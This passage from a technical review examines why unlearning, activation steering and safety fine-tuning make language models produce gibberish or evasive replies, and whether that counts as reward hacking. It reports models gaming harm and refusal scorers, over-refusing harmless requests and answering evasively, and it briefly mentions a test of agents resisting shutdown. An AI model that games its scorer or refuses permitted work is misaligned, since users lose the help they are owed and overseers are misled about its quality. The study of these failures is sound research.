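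These harm rates are for prompts used in training, but the rates on new harmful prompts were also between 1% and 7% after unlearning. The KL penalty seems to have kept most of the damage out of replies to ordinary questions, although Llama's reward fell noticeably under gradient ascent.

For OPT-1.3B, gradient ascent nearly eliminated harmful replies but left text with very little variety. The random answers appear to restore the variety but also slightly increase harmful replies. They did not restore it in the two larger models, where diversity stayed below 0.3. Llama's high diversity score under gradient ascent doesn't indicate readable text. Its printed replies to harmful prompts are mostly the word "text" repeated without spaces, and the measure may have counted each long string as one distinct item.

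The effect of the random answers is also hard to isolate, because the runs with and without them used different settings. For OPT-1.3B, the run with random answers used a learning rate (the step size for updating the weights) a tenth as large as the run without them. For the larger models, the runs with random answers gave the forget loss 20 and 40 times as much weight. OPT-1.3B's replies may therefore have stayed diverse because of the lower learning rate, and the larger models' diversity may have stayed low because of the greater weight on the forget loss.

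The printed samples from OPT-1.3B are also worse than you would expect from its diversity score of 0.832. They include seven replies to harmful prompts from the training data, all written by the version trained with random answers. Five are blank and one is the single word "I". The seventh, a reply to a question about whom to steal money from, is a remark about the size of the solar system, which is the kind of fluent but irrelevant text that the random answers were meant to teach.

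Yao and colleagues tried the same approach on copyrighted text, using a Harry Potter novel as the forget set. The share of prompts that drew out recognisable passages fell to 0% or 1% in all three models. Diversity fell to 0.007 in every case, with or without random answers, because most of the output was one repeated character.

### A stock sentence instead of noise

Yao and colleagues also compared their gradient ascent method with reinforcement learning from human feedback on OPT-1.3B. Reinforcement learning left 4% of replies harmful, compared with 1% for gradient ascent, and took about 50 times as long to run. They describe their result as better alignment performance, which is accurate for harm rate, but the gradient ascent model's replies were much less diverse, with a diversity of 0.118 compared with 0.868 for the reinforcement learning model.

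Another of their experiments weakens the case for accepting nonsense. They replaced the random answers with one fixed sentence, "I can't assist it", and adjusted the weights of the three losses. The harm rate was again 1%, and diversity was 0.864. Writing one sentence takes almost no effort, so even a developer with no collection of good answers can train the model to give a readable reply. The reply is evasive, but it at least shows the user that the model has declined, while a blank reply looks like a fault. The researchers also suggest leaving the model as it is and having a program replace any nonsensical output with a stock sentence.

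The fixed sentence matters because these models were unlikely to refuse on their own. Unlike Anthropic's early assistants, the OPT and Llama models in this study had not previously been trained as assistants. Gradient ascent on harmful answers can only redistribute probability among replies a model already tends to give.

### Damage that spreads and damage that stays

Later experiments differ on how much else goes wrong when replies to the forget set collapse. Li and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove 10% of the authors in the TOFU benchmark from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. When asked what an invented author's parents did for a living, the model wrote "always always always" and continued in the same way. TOFU's three forgetting scores were all zero, the best possible value.

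The same thing happened in a version with 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues print examples in which it repeated "always" in answer to questions about the removed authors, and also about authors it was supposed to remember, real authors and general facts. This illustrates the failure of shared weights, because one word had become the most likely continuation on unrelated prompts. The researchers give examples rather than a count, and they had the models pick the most probable token every time, which makes loops more likely than random sampling does. But random sampling could hardly help a model that favours one word so strongly on every kind of question.

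Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, found much more contained damage. They started with SimNPO, a gentler method related to gradient ascent, and added a regulariser, which is an extra term in the loss. The regulariser acts on the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text. It pulls the representation of each forget-set question towards that of a paraphrase and pushes it away from those of retain-set questions.

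They varied the strength of this term on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and generated answers to all 400 questions in the forget set. A classifier trained to recognise gibberish estimated how likely each answer was to be clean text. They also measured repetition as the most common four-token sequence's share of all four-token sequences. The unlearning score combines forgetting with usefulness on other material.

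| Strength | Probability of clean text | Share of most common sequence | Refusals | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.868 | 0.056 | 0% | 0.688 |
| 0.3 | 0.887 | 0.076 | 0% | 0.766 |
| 0.5 | 0.781 | 0.228 | 0% | 0.781 |
| 1.0 | 0.585 | 0.474 | 0% | 0.785 |
| 2.0 | 0.481 | 0.618 | 0% | 0.780 |

The model did not refuse at any strength of the regulariser. Low strengths made its answers slightly more coherent, but higher ones made them increasingly repetitive. The unlearning score peaked at a strength of 1.0, where a single four-token sequence made up nearly half of the text. Tang and Khanna explain that the forgetting part of the score rewards a model for not reproducing the old answer, which repetitive nonsense also achieves. At a strength of 0.3, the model had already gained about 80% of the eventual improvement in the score without becoming less coherent.

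Nonsensical output does not fully explain the gains at higher strengths. When the researchers retrained the models on a tenth of the forget set, the one trained at a strength of 1.0 recovered the removed answers more slowly than the one trained without the regulariser. However, resistance to relearning was strongest at 0.3, so this test gives no reason to prefer 1.0, where the output was less coherent.

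The repetition was confined to questions about the removed authors, unlike the damage from gradient ascent. Tang and Khanna compared the model at a strength of 1.0 with plain SimNPO on 13 measures of general ability, including knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions. Eight scores improved, and none fell by more than 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1. Where the researchers could calculate standard errors, all the differences were small enough to be due to chance. A model can therefore produce nonsense on one subject while remaining about as capable on others, so testing only its general ability would miss the problem.

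The mild setting was not always the safest. Developers may receive successive requests to remove material, so Tang and Khanna ran four rounds of unlearning on news articles with Llama 2. At a strength of 0.3, the model's score for knowledge it was supposed to keep fell from 0.473 after the first round to 0.061 after the fourth. At 1.0, it fell only from 0.423 to 0.410.

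## What happens when a behaviour is suppressed inside the network?

Gradient ascent changes a model's weights, whereas steering, the method used in the CausalDetox experiments, changes only the model's activations as it generates text. Both can produce gibberish, but for different reasons.

### How steering works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its own output to this list. Write $h$ for the list at one chosen layer. To steer the model, a developer collects some replies that show a behaviour and some that don't, averages $h$ over each group and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction $v$. While the model writes, the program replaces

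$$h\quad\text{with}\quad h+\alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength. A positive $\alpha$ amplifies the behaviour and a negative one suppresses it.

At $\alpha=-1$, the average activation for replies with the behaviour moves to the average for replies without it, and the later layers handle such activations all the time. At $\alpha=-5$, it lands four times the original gap beyond that point, where ordinary text may never produce activations. The later layers learned to turn activations into words only for the kinds that came up in training, so there is no reason to expect sensible words from other kinds. The direction $v$ also includes accidental differences between the two groups of replies, and a large $|\alpha|$ amplifies those too.

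The developer calculates $v$ from averages and sets $\alpha$ by hand, so this procedure doesn't maximise a score or reward gibberish. That changes only if someone tries several values of $\alpha$ and keeps the one with the lowest harm score, since that score may be low because the output is gibberish.

### Suppressing a trait and amplifying it

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two chat models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, towards and away from six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and defeatism. For each trait, they combined five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions to the model) with 20 questions to get 200 replies. One prompt in each pair asked for the trait and the other for its absence. A judge model scored the steered replies for coherence from 0 to 100.

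When the researchers suppressed a trait, coherence stayed stable up to a point and then declined with further suppression, whereas amplifying a trait reduced coherence at lower strengths and more steeply. This happened with all six traits in both models. The table gives the coherence of single replies from Qwen when its system prompt already included an instruction to show the trait being amplified.

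| Trait | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=2.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 78.3 | 45.6 | 0.3 |
| Passion | 94.4 | 91.9 | 18.8 |
| Defeatism | 89.5 | 70.8 | 37.1 |

At $\alpha=2.5$, the humorous reply about recycling consisted largely of the word "like", and its humour score had dropped from 87.9 to 55.9, so the extra strength no longer produced the trait.

The researchers think amplification pushes a model towards text it hardly ever writes, while suppression pushes it towards neutral text. Another of their measurements suggests that the kind of text the model is pushed towards matters more than the sign of $\alpha$. They scored, from 0 to 100, how well steering could control a trait while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For evil in Qwen, suppression scored 98.6 and amplification only 2.0. For passion, suppression scored 59.5 and amplification 90.0. Enthusiastic text is more common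 than malicious text, at least from a model with safety training. The comparison is rough, because the suppression and amplification tests started from different system prompts.

Izawa and colleagues also attribute the problem to where developers usually steer, the residual stream. It combines the output of every earlier layer, so a direction measured there captures much besides the trait. They found three attention heads in a single layer that contributed strongly to most of the traits, and steered only those. This raised the score for suppressing evil in Llama from 42.5 to 99.8, and for suppressing hallucination from 13.7 to 89.2. Steering only heads can still produce gibberish, as it did in the CausalDetox experiments, but those experiments steered at least 18 heads in the settings where that happened.

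The researchers also suppressed traits by setting the output of the most important heads to zero. The trait scores fell sharply and coherence stayed stable. This method can't overshoot the way steering can, because a head's output can't be reduced past zero.

Common benchmarks would have missed much of the damage from steering. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, changed by at most 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where coherence had collapsed. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, fell modestly, but coherence had already broken down at lower strengths. MMLU scores may have stayed stable partly because the researchers steered only the tokens of the reply, and a multiple-choice answer has very few.

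Amplification does damage well beyond these six traits. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried to induce 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from double spacing to imitating Marie Curie, at strengths from 1 to 20. Average coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 when they asked for the behaviour in the prompt. Relevance to the question was 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two models they prompted. The steered model often displayed the behaviour without answering the question, so some of its failures were off-topic rather than garbled.

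These averages cover all trials, probably including many at strengths nobody would use in practice. Trait scores typically peaked at low or moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped throughout. Bas and Novak also found that directions calculated from more examples could be applied at higher strengths before quality collapsed. This fits the idea that accidental differences in $v$ cause part of the damage, because a larger sample averages more of them out.

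### Steering only the tokens that need it

Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token, including tokens that show no sign of the unwanted behaviour. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared this fixed steering with two selective methods. They trained a simple classifier to separate the activations of good and bad replies, which gave them both a direction and a boundary. Write $\hat v$ for the direction scaled to length 1, $\rho$ for a token's position along it and $m$ for the boundary. Both selective methods leave a token alone if $\rho$ is at or above $m$. Otherwise they change its activations as follows:

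- **Target steering** replaces $h$ with $h+(s-\rho)\hat v$, which moves the token to a fixed position $s$ on the good side.
- **Mirror steering** replaces $h$ with $h+2\alpha(m-\rho)\hat v$, which at $\alpha=1$ moves the token as far past the boundary as it was short of it.

Suppose the boundary is at 0. At $\alpha=1$, mirror steering moves a token at −3 to 3 and one at −0.1 to 0.1, and leaves a token at 2 unchanged. Fixed steering would push all three by the same amount.

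The researchers gave models system prompts that told them to behave badly, and then steered them back. In the dishonesty test, the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in some code, and the affected user asked about it. In the dismissiveness test, users described emotional difficulties. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, where the trait is honesty in the first test and compassion in the second:

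| Suppressed behaviour | Steering | Trait score | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty | None | 24 | 94 | 82.2% |
| | Fixed | 75 | 89 | about 69% |
| | Target | 77 | 87 | 65.8% |
| | Mirror | 62 | 89 | 78.9% |
| Dismissiveness | None | 25 | 88 | 82.2% |
| | Fixed | 78 | 87 | about 75% |
| | Target | 75 | 91 | 78.3% |
| | Mirror | 71 | 95 | 82.1% |

The coherence scores are all fairly high partly because the researchers looked for settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence of a well-behaved model. Selective steering improved coherence in the dismissiveness test but not in the dishonesty test. It more clearly helped preserve the model's other abilities, and mirror steering did this best. But mirror steering also restored the least honesty. On a second model, Qwen 3.6 27B, it brought honesty only to 54, compared with 80 for fixed steering.

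Target steering lost over 16 points on MMLU in the dishonesty test because the classifier's boundary was misplaced for ordinary text. Many tokens in harmless questions fell on the "dishonest" side, so the method steered them too. The same method lost no more than about 0.6 points on Qwen. Selective steering therefore depends on how accurate its classifier is, and developers have to check that on each model.

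Fixed steering degraded replies the most in a later test on toxicity. At $\alpha=3$ it raised Llama's non-toxicity score from 19.6 to 85.0, and the replies scored 90.5 for coherence. But on AlpacaEval, which compares replies to ordinary instructions, a judge preferred the steered model to the unsteered one only 6% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. Across all the strengths tested, the figure was 44–51% for target steering and 49–53% for mirror steering. The AlpacaEval test used steering at a slightly later layer, so the two results for fixed steering come from slightly different settings. Still, a model can write coherent replies to the prompts a developer is watching and do badly on ordinary instructions.

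Repetition also built up over long conversations under fixed steering. In the dismissiveness test, the share of repeated short phrases within a reply rose from about 4% to about 18% by turn 9, while it stayed stable under mirror steering. In single replies, fixed steering at strengths of 4 or more raised the average length from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. The limit was 1,024 tokens, so many of these replies probably ran until they were cut off.

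Herbster and colleagues also measured how far steering moved the activations. On Qwen, the highest fixed strengths moved activations to about 50 standard deviations from the average honest reply and about 100 from the average compassionate one. The selective methods stayed near zero for compassion and reached about 15 for honesty. This fits the idea that large strengths produce activations unlike any from training, but distance alone can't explain the loss of coherence. At $\alpha=3$ in the compassion test, fixed steering had probably moved Qwen's activations tens of standard deviations, and the replies still scored 95 for coherence.

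### Training the model to misdirect itself

Representation misdirection, an unlearning method, builds a similar shift into the weights. The best-known version trains the model to minimise

$$\lVert h_{\text{forget}}-c\,u\rVert^2+a\,\lVert h_{\text{retain}}-h^{0}_{\text{retain}}\rVert^2,$$

averaged over the training examples. The first term pulls the activations for forget-set text towards $u$, a random vector that stays the same throughout training, scaled by $c$. The second keeps the activations for retain-set text close to $h^{0}_{\text{retain}}$, their values in the original model, and $a$ sets its weight. Unlike steering, this is optimisation, but the loss depends only on activations. A garbled reply and a clear one would count the same if they came from the same activations.

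A random vector almost certainly has no meaning that the later layers can use. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a space with many dimensions, such a vector is nearly perpendicular to any given meaningful direction. With 4,096 dimensions, a typical size for the models in the paper, its formula gives about a 99% chance that the cosine of the angle between the two is between -0.05 and 0.05. Earlier researchers had argued that random targets can make a model incoherent for this reason.

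Dang and colleagues replaced the random vector with a meaningful one, a direction for a concept such as truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal. They trained models to add this direction to their activations for hazardous biology and cybersecurity texts. Forgetting worked about as well as with a random vector. Mistral 7B's accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions about the hazardous material fell from 55.7% to 25.5% with a random vector and to 25.0% with the truthfulness vector (guessing would give 25%).

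The researchers had to choose one random vector before training and keep it fixed. When they drew a new one at every step, the updates cancelled out and accuracy on the hazardous questions hardly changed. Ordinary steering with the truthfulness direction, without training, changed how truthful the answers were but didn't selectively remove the hazardous knowledge.

In all ten comparisons on truthfulness, sentiment, refusal and social bias, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was lower with the meaningful vector than with a random one, by between 0.1 and 3.2 points. Taken individually, most of these gaps could be due to chance.

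Evidence is mixed on whether meaningful vectors keep replies usable. The researchers asked the unlearned models to label film reviews as positive or negative in one word, and counted replies that were neither. On positive reviews, Mistral gave such invalid replies 93.2% of the time after training with a random vector and 1.2% with a vector for negative sentiment. On negative reviews, the figures were 0.5% with a random vector and 12.1% with a vector for positive sentiment. Film reviews have nothing to do with biology or cybersecurity, so the 93.2% reflects damage well beyond the forget set. Valid replies could also be wrong, and the model trained towards negative sentiment called 62.8% of the positive reviews negative, up from 10.2% before unlearning.

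Using a refusal vector for dangerous topics should at least produce readable replies, but it can also make a model refuse harmless requests. When Dang and colleagues used one on Llama 3 8B, the share of harmless instructions it refused rose from 3.8% to 100%, compared with 4.8% after training with a random vector. They counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which can misclassify individual replies but hardly explains a jump of this size. The retain set was Wikipedia text, so it contained no examples of ordinary requests being answered. MMLU accuracy fell only from 63.8% to 62.5%.

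## Is this reward hacking, or only damage to the model?

Steering and gradient ascent can garble a model's text without rewarding the model for it. Anthropic's early assistants, by contrast, gave stock replies that their reward model scored highly. Whether either failure is reward hacking depends on how the term is defined and on evidence about what produced the replies.

### Two definitions and a rival

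Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such results to the specification, not the learning algorithm. Leaving out one criterion makes it easier for a worthless solution to satisfy the specification.

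Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical definition. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which here means a model with its reply probabilities. Write $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ for the average proxy score of policy $\pi$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for the average of what the developers really want. The proxy is hackable if training could choose between two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

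$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')>J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi')<J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

To apply this to the five replies about cleaning products, suppose the true reward is 1 for the safe answer, 0.2 for the stock refusal, 0 for the off-topic and garbled texts, and −5 for the harmful answer. The proxy is the negative of the harm score. Under the graded score, a model that always gives the safe answer has a proxy score of −0.08 and a true reward of 1, and a model that always prints the garbled text scores 0 on both. Switching from the first model to the second raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, so the graded score is hackable.

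The yes-or-no verdict is hackable too, because a language model can mix replies. A model that gives the safe answer 99% of the time and the harmful answer 1% of the time has a proxy score of −0.01 and a true reward of 0.94, while the model that only prints garbled text has a perfect proxy score of 0 and a true reward of 0. If each model could only ever give one reply, the verdict would be unhackable, because it gives all four harmless replies the same score. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if training can reach every mixture of behaviours, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two ranks them all equal.

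Nearly every proxy is therefore hackable, but Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. For example, when all the safe replies score the same, the best model under a KL penalty produces almost no gibberish.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking by the outcome of training. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning, which excludes scores that were never sensible targets. Reward hacking then occurs if the optimised model has a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. Laidlaw and colleagues regard nonsensical replies after training on human preferences as a clear case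 of reward hacking, but they wouldn't necessarily count mediocre replies.

Under their threshold, a model that prints only gibberish surprisingly doesn't count as reward hacking in the four-reply example. The reference model there gave the harmful answer 60% of the time and averages about −2.7 with the true rewards above, so gibberish is an improvement. Gibberish would count as reward hacking only if a harmful answer did less than about half as much harm as a useful answer does good, or if the reference model had been mostly useful. This definition doesn't account for the better model that the same training produced at $\beta=0.1$, where nearly half the replies were useful and almost none were harmful.

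### The argument and where it can fail

The argument that a harmless but nonsensical reply is reward hacking has four premises:

1. The intended goal includes usefulness.
2. The proxy score omits it.
3. Training raised the proxy score.
4. It did so by making degenerate or evasive replies more common.

Developers who accept nonsense do not have the intended goal described in the first premise. Yao and colleagues were content with blank replies to harmful prompts, so they had not misspecified their goal for those prompts. Krakovna and colleagues similarly say that when researchers use Atari games to test learning algorithms, it doesn't matter whether a high score comes from a loophole. Over-refusal can also be the developers' choice. Lambert traces it in early chat models to training methods and data guidelines that set the desired balance between safety and other abilities. If a needless refusal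 follows from those guidelines, the model has done what the developers specified, even if they chose badly.

A model can hack a reward even when the reward is meant to encourage refusal. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, rewarded some models for replies that a classifier labelled as refusals. Asked how Marlon Brando's method acting had influenced film, one model answered only, "This method is transformative." The classifier labelled this a refusal, although the model had neither declined nor claimed ignorance. This was reward hacking, because the intended behaviour was a plain refusal.

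Toxicity tuning is the clearest case of a reward that leaves out usefulness. One reward in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) is 1 minus the Perspective API score, and the task treats only toxicity as undesirable. Anthropic's early reward models are a less clear case, because the researchers also trained them on helpfulness comparisons, but the models gave usefulness too little weight on prompts that looked hostile.

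A reward can sometimes leave something out safely. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If its reward covers two of them, the robot can't raise that reward by choosing rooms that are worth less overall. If the reward covers only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is worth more. In this example, an omission is safe if everything left out is worth no more in total than any single item that remains. Usefulness is most of what people want from an assistant, so it is much too valuable to leave out by this standard.

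Steering at a fixed strength involves no training and no score, so training can't have raised a proxy score. Gradient ascent is harder to classify. Skalse and colleagues count any search as optimisation if its successive policies tend to score higher on the proxy, and gradient ascent qualifies if the proxy is the model's loss on unwanted text. The absence of a reward model doesn't rule out reward hacking either. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) note that methods which learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model show similar over-optimisation.

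Gradient ascent fails on the last premise instead. As the four-token example showed, raising the loss doesn't require gibberish, and the loss is the same whatever text replaces the unwanted token. The gibberish came from large updates to weights that many prompts share. Likewise, if a model garbles its answer about how to boil an egg, and training never scored such questions, the garbling earned no reward. It is collateral damage, even if the model was also hacking its proxy on other prompts.

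You can't tell from a good score how a model got it. Çağatan and Zhao tested language models as agents in small grid worlds, with a hidden score for safe behaviour. In one world, a certain tile could shut the agent down, and the hidden score rewarded agents that did not resist this. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored about as high as possible because it mistook the tile for something to collect and walked onto it. A damaged model can also get a good harm score by accident, since gibberish contains no usable instructions.

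However, damage from steering or unlearning can become reward hacking when developers choose the strength using a score that rewards nonsense. Someone who keeps whichever steering strength gives the lowest toxicity score is running a search, and in the CausalDetox experiments that search would have picked gibberish. The same can happen when researchers choose an unlearning strength if repetitive nonsense scores well on their measure of forgetting.

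### Whether hacking requires intent

The word "hacking" suggests a system that understands a loophole and means to use it. Some definitions encourage this reading. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a model that exploits a flaw in its reward function. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) treats specification gaming as the general failure and reward hacking as a related one with more emphasis on exploitation. So it may seem odd to say that a model repeating "cour" is exploiting anything.

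But the definitions above require neither understanding nor intent. Skalse and colleagues' definition requires only a search process, and one of their examples is an electronic circuit, designed by artificial evolution, that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) discuss agents trained on NetHack, a game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return. Winning is too rare to provide a usable training signal, so researchers commonly reward the in-game score. Many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters. Dharna and colleagues write that these agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable", but still class it as reward hacking. Best-of-$n$ sampling is an even simpler case, in which a program that sorts replies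 by score can select gibberish without having any intentions.

Intent matters more for predicting what a model will do after training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for what models learn from flawed rewards during training. It separately studies specification gaming, in which a deployed model exploits flaws in the task it has been given. A model that looks for loopholes in its instructions might find new ones in new tasks. Printing whitespace in response to harmful prompts is much weaker evidence that a model looks for loopholes.

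### Three checks

Three questions help to separate reward hacking from damage:

1. Would a fluent, harmless reply have scored as well?
2. Does the degeneration appear only where the penalty applies?
3. Does it disappear when developers correct the scorer or reduce the pressure?

Developers can compare the scores of nonsensical and ordinary replies by running both through the training scorer on the same prompts. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, gibberish beat GPT-5's answers by about 26 points on average, so there was clearly an incentive to produce it. If the scores are equal, damage is more likely. Developers need to compare the average score for each kind of reply, because one good example can be misleading.

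Balbastre and colleagues illustrate this in their experiments. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes to stop giving information about ten famous people, using the same GRPO procedure with different rewards. They wanted the models to discuss the broader subject instead, such as martial arts in general when asked about Bruce Lee's fighting style. Before this training, they briefly fine-tuned each model on broad answers so that it would produce some during GRPO.

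One reward was 1 if the reply contained none of the terms on a forbidden list, and 0 otherwise. Another came from a judge model that gave full marks only to useful, broad answers that revealed nothing specific to the person. A different judge then labelled replies to new questions, sometimes giving one reply several labels. The table gives the median percentage of replies with each label across the ten people.

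| Model size | Reward | Useful broad answer | Refusal or avoidance | Reveals information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Word list | 5.8 | 98.3 | 2.5 |
| | Judge | 98.3 | 70.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.5B | Word list | 1.7 | 99.2 | 0.8 |
| | Judge | 99.2 | 60.8 | 3.3 |
| 3B | Word list | 60.0 | 73.3 | 32.5 |
| | Judge | 98.3 | 82.5 | 1.7 |
| 7B | Word list | 95.8 | 18.3 | 50.0 |
| | Judge | 98.3 | 77.5 | 1.7 |

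Under the word list, a broad answer with no forbidden terms scores the same as a refusal, but the two smallest models almost always refused or avoided the subject. This is probably because several sentences about martial arts are more likely to include a forbidden term than a short refusal, so refusals scored better on average. The 7B model wrote useful broad answers but often revealed information as well, probably in words that weren't on the list. The high avoidance rates under the judge's reward are partly what the researchers wanted, because the label includes avoiding the topic of the question.

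In this experiment, the small models stopped evading and gave useful answers when only the reward changed, which is strong evidence that the word list had caused the evasion. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that reports on reward hacking state whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed.

A bad behaviour that persists after the scorer is corrected is harder to interpret, though, because training may never have sampled a better one. When Balbastre and colleagues skipped the preliminary fine-tuning, training with the judge's reward began to work in only 8 of 40 combinations of model and person, and in none with the 7B model, because the models produced too few broad answers for the reward to reinforce.

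Evasion can also persist in a different form. Another reward in the study combined the word list with a bonus for replies that the classifier did not recognise as refusals. When asked about Karl Marx, one 1.5B model wrote paragraphs about its programming and ethical boundaries. The classifier did not count this reply as a refusal, but it was still evasive. Here the persistence supports the reward hacking explanation, because the evasion changed to suit the new reward.

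Reducing the pressure is less informative because it helps with both reward hacking and damage to the model. Laidlaw and colleagues trained language models against a small reward model and used a larger one to stand in for the true reward. On the larger model, the base model scored 16.37. Training without regularisation lowered this to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81. The drop was reward hacking, and staying closer to the base model prevented it. But lowering the strength of steering also restores coherence, even though steering doesn't optimise a score that could be hacked.

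A more decisive test would keep the optimisation pressure unchanged and give gibberish the same score as a fluent, harmless reply. If the model still produced gibberish when it earned no extra reward, the training method would be the likely cause. Adding a reward for coherence would be a less clear test, because it would discourage gibberish whatever the cause.

Where the nonsense appears is weaker evidence of its cause. If it affects ordinary prompts, damage is more likely, but rewarded habits can also spread, as therapy advice did in Anthropic's early assistants. Nonsense limited to the suppressed topic may still be damage. The repetition that Tang and Khanna found was confined to questions about the removed authors, but no scorer had rated the model's replies in training, so the model had no score to exploit.

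### How the four cases come out

| Case | Would a fluent, harmless reply score as well? | Only where the penalty applies? | Does a better scorer or less pressure help? | Reward hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity tuning without a KL penalty | Unknown, as the published loops have no scores | Can't tell, as the penalty covered every prompt | A KL penalty prevented the loops | Partly fits |
| Evasive assistants | Often not, as refusals could outscore useful answers | Mostly, but evasion spread to mildly sensitive prompts | New labels and principles removed most of it | Fits |
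| Gradient ascent | Yes, as the loss ignores what replaces the bad text | Sometimes, but it can reach ordinary prompts | Less training helps, but no scorer rates the replies | Misleads |
| Steering | No score is involved | No, as ordinary instructions can suffer too | Lower strength restores coherence | Misleads |

Evasive assistants fit the description of reward hacking best, although Bai and colleagues changed other parts of the training along with the harm labels, so the corrected scorer may not be the only cause of the improvement. Developers still guard against the problem. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) reward safe final answers to harmful prompts, but they also include harmless prompts with a separate reward for helpfulness, to keep the model from collapsing into strict refusals.

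For toxicity tuning, the missing evidence would be easy to collect. Researchers could score the loops from Faal and colleagues and the readable continuations with the same toxicity classifier. If the loops scored as less toxic, the label "reward hacking" would fit, but if the scores were equal, the loops would more likely be a side effect of unstable training.

Gradient ascent and steering are more like reward hacking when developers select the result by a score that gibberish satisfies. Without that selection, developers who call the failure reward hacking will look for a loophole that played no part in it.

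### What to repair

The diagnosis determines whether a better optimiser would help. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate, unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. If a scorer rates gibberish above sensible replies, improving the algorithm can therefore make the replies worse, so developers need to fix the objective. They could score usefulness as well as harm, or supply examples of the replies they want.

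If the updates are breaking the model, the solution is a better method, such as a bounded loss or steering that changes only the tokens that need it. A new scorer might not help, since plain gradient ascent doesn't produce any replies for it to rate.

Repairing an objective can take several attempts. Dharna and colleagues describe agents in the computer game StarCraft II that were rewarded for damaging enemy units, and that let the enemies' shields regenerate so they could damage them again. After the researchers fixed this, the agents found a way to break the game simulator. The judge's reward in the study by Balbastre and colleagues was also imperfect. It gave full marks to an answer about martial arts that was generic, factually doubtful and cut off before the end.

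Skalse and colleagues conclude that unhackable proxies are so rare that developers who optimise a reward have to limit either the policies training can reach or the optimisation itself. A KL penalty or early stopping can do this, and may also limit damage from unstable updates, so both are reasonable first measures for a developer who can't yet tell which problem a model has. But better replies alone won't show which problem it was.

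## How is coherence measured, and how do the measures fail?

A harm score can't distinguish a useful reply from a garbled one, so researchers also need a measure of coherence. They use text statistics, trained classifiers, language-model judges, human raters and general benchmarks. Each can miss some kinds of useless reply, including kinds that optimising against harm tends to produce.

### Perplexity of the model's own replies

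One check that takes little compute is the perplexity of the replies under the reference model. Random tokens raise it sharply, because that model assigns each of them a very low probability.

Endless repetition lowers perplexity. Language models assign high probability to the continuation of a pattern, so a loop becomes more predictable as it goes on. Suppose a reply repeats one word 100 times, and the reference model gives the first occurrence a probability of 1/1000 and each later one 0.95. The perplexity is about 1.13, which is lower than that of almost any sensible answer, so a developer who treats lower perplexity as better would prefer the loop.

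Yao and colleagues had this problem when they measured fluency as the perplexity of their unlearned models' replies under the original model. Whenever more than 80% of the text was a single repeated character, they replaced the score with "NM", for "not meaningful". This rule caught four of the six unlearned models in their main experiment. It missed the Llama 2 model that mostly repeated the word "text", because a repeated word isn't a repeated character. That model scored 1.288, compared with 0.799 for the original. (Perplexity can't be below 1, so these figures are probably logarithms of it.)

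Some of the other scores are misleading too. On harmful prompts, OPT-1.3B scored 2.655 before unlearning, 3.414 after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and 1.509 after gradient ascent with random answers. A lower score is supposed to mean more fluent replies, but most of the printed replies to harmful training prompts from the version with the lowest score were blank.

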